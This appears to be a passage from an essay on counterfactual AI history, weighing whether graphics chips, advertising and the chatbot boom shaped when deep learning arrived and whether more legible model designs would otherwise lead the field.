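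AI's users have changed in a similar way. Gamers paid for the chips, and people who wanted help with writing paid for the chatbots. Companies then turned the same kind of model into agents. The early buyers had no reason to pay for protection against a danger that came with this later use. A chatbot that makes something up may mislead one reader, who can check the claim, but an agent with the same fault and access to a hospital's records could harm patients who have never used it.

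The comparison is weaker in other ways. A reactor operates for forty years or more, and regulators wrote many of their rules with light water in mind, while AI companies replace their models every few months. The Navy was not a commercial customer, and neither was the French state when it switched to light water. If an early buyer's needs can distort a technology, a government buyer's needs can too. An AI programme run by a defence ministry, for example, might put speed and secrecy ahead of readable reasoning.

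### Whether someone else would have found it

Many people reject these stories because they think important discoveries will happen whoever pays for the research. Their best evidence is that different people often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace each developed the theory of natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. Robert Merton later argued that even such lists were too short, because a scientist who sees a rival's paper usually drops the project, and nobody records the near miss.

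The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 why this evidence is weaker than it looks. In his example, a thousand blindfolded people each reach at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, 264 apples have two or more people reaching for them, 368 have one, and 368 have none. Duplicate discoveries are therefore common even when people miss more than a third of what they could have found, and we can't list the missed discoveries as we can the duplicates.

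The economist Jacob Schmookler also complained that lists like Ogburn and Thomas's often put quite different inventions under one name. This matters for technology because two teams that invent "the telephone" may build devices with different faults, just as two countries that invented nuclear power built different reactors.

The historian Peter Bowler drew a similar distinction in *Darwin Deleted* (2013) between whether a discovery is nearly inevitable and whether its timing and form depend on who makes it. The book imagines that Darwin drowned on the voyage of the *Beagle*. Bowler thinks biologists would still have accepted evolution in the nineteenth century, but that natural selection would not have become prominent until the twentieth. He thinks Wallace's version was too different to have had the same effect.

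Many discoveries in AI have been made more than once. Researchers invented backpropagation at least three times. In 2011, a year before Hinton's students won the ImageNet contest, Dan Cireşan and colleagues at a publicly funded institute in Switzerland trained a deep network on graphics chips that beat human performance at recognising traffic signs. Baidu, the Chinese search company, published evidence in 2017 that models improve predictably with scale, more than two years before OpenAI published its better-known scaling laws. The Baidu and OpenAI results are less independent than they appear, because Amodei worked at Baidu before he joined OpenAI.

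Judging from these cases, someone would probably have found deep learning and scaling once suitable chips existed. The cases are much weaker evidence about when the chips would have arrived or which kind of network people would have scaled.

### Deep learning without games and advertising

People often claim that deep learning would have come much later without consumer and advertising markets. This claim treats several separate causes as one. Video game sales funded the chips, consumer websites supplied the photographs that went into ImageNet, and advertising made Google rich enough to hire the researchers.

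Removing all of these markets would be a huge change to history, comparable to making the Soviet Union democratic, and would also remove cheap personal computers and most of the web. A smaller change would be for Nvidia to decide in 2006 not to make its graphics chips easy to program for other work. Nvidia could easily have made that choice, since the effort was expensive and had few customers at first. But some researchers had already run neural networks on graphics chips by then, using awkward workarounds, and other manufacturers would probably have offered better tools within a few years.

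The more interesting counterfactual removes the graphics chips themselves. The length of the delay would depend on how much more expensive the calculations would have been without them. Suppose computing costs halve every two years without demand from gamers. The table shows how long researchers would have to wait for the cost to fall to what Hinton's students paid in 2012, and how long if a government were willing to pay ten times as much.

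| Extra cost without graphics chips | Delay on the same budget | Delay on ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 years | none |
| 30 times | 10 years | 3 years |
| 100 times | 13 years | 7 years |

The winning network trained for about a week on two graphics cards that cost roughly $500 each, so ten times the budget would still have been a small research grant. Governments were also buying other parallel computers. IBM installed a Blue Gene machine at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, in 2004, and IBM researchers later trained speech-recognition networks on a newer model. The obstacle would have been persuading anyone to keep using such machines on an unfashionable idea until it worked, whereas students could experiment on cheap graphics cards without asking permission.

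Governments' choices support that concern. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, which spent around $400 million over ten years on parallel computers for logic programming. The United States responded with a military programme that spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 and also put little into neural networks. Both programmes were well funded and had no consumers to please, yet they mainly backed the approach that most experts then favoured. The timing limits what we can infer, though, because no computer of the 1980s was fast enough for deep learning to show its strengths. Public money also sustained neural network research later, when the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small group under Hinton in 2004, at a time when few others would.

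The claim about chips meets the criteria fairly well. Its mechanism is clear, it fits what we know about manufacturing costs, and the experience of earlier parallel computers supports it. A delay of three to ten years is plausible, but nothing supports a delay of several decades. The claim about advertising is weaker, since the Toronto and Swiss teams succeeded before Google's money reached them. Advertising revenue probably mattered much more afterwards, when models became too expensive for universities.

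Even a ten-year delay might not have made AI safer, since the eventual method might have been the same.

### Legible designs without the chatbot boom

The other claim, which bears directly on safety, is that without the commercial success of chatbots, designs that are easier for people to understand would lead the field today.

The obvious small change is for OpenAI not to release ChatGPT in November 2022. This is easy to imagine, because OpenAI called it a research preview and did not expect it to become so popular. But it changes little, because Anthropic had already built its own chatbot that summer and Google had one too. For the boom not to happen, people would have to try these chatbots and lose interest, perhaps because the chatbots made too many mistakes.

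The transformer was already ahead by then. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has government backing, announced a transformer-based model with 1.75 trillion weights. In July 2022 more than a thousand researchers released BLOOM, a transformer they had trained on a French public supercomputer. Neither project depended on chatbot revenue. In 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, also a transformer, which they designed to be unusually open about its training data. All three teams built on research from American companies, so these are not independent trials. But the teams were free to try a more legible design, at least on a small scale, and they focused on openness and languages instead.

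Publicly funded researchers have also developed designs that are harder to interpret. Geiping's team, based at universities and research institutes, trained its recurrent-depth model on Frontier, a US government supercomputer.

The evidence that fits the claim least well comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory financed by a hedge fund. It released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. In an early version, the written reasoning switched between languages and was hard to follow. DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, and reported that this made the model slightly worse at its tasks but easier for people to read. It accepted the loss because users prefer text they can understand. Although this doesn't show that the reasoning was honest, commercial demand favoured legibility in this case.

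There is some evidence on the other side. Public funders seem more willing than companies to pay for legibility as an end in itself. The US military's research agency ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, and a British government agency has set aside £59 million for AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Japan's Fifth Generation project also backed logic programming, whose rules people could read, but it chose the method because it looked powerful, and it wanted to help Japanese computer makers. The project produced working machines, but ordinary computers soon caught up with them, and few people found a use for the software.

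The biggest problem with the claim is that its conditions conflict. The most promising legible designs are expensive. OpenAI's sparse transformers need at least 100 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability. If chatbots had failed and the largest training budget had fallen from $100 million to $10 million, a sparse model trained on that budget would have matched an ordinary model that cost $100,000 at most. For legible designs to lead in that world, someone would have to replace the lost money and accept much weaker models. A government might do this, but then its decision would explain the result better than the failure of chatbots would.

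The claim is therefore weak by historians' standards. It depends on a long chain of events, and the laboratories closest to the world it imagines mostly chose the same architecture as the companies. It could still be true, because all those laboratories were following a direction that companies had already set.

It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that OpenAI would have waited longer to put recurrent depth into a leading model if companies had not been competing on the price of agents. The counterfactual change is small, the causal chain is short, and OpenAI already knew how to build the alternative. Geiping's model doesn't refute this claim, because building a small research model is much less risky than selling a large one to millions of people. The claim is plausible but untested, and OpenAI has not confirmed the design. One test would be whether capable laboratories that sell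 nothing keep using standard designs after the cheaper one has been shown to work.
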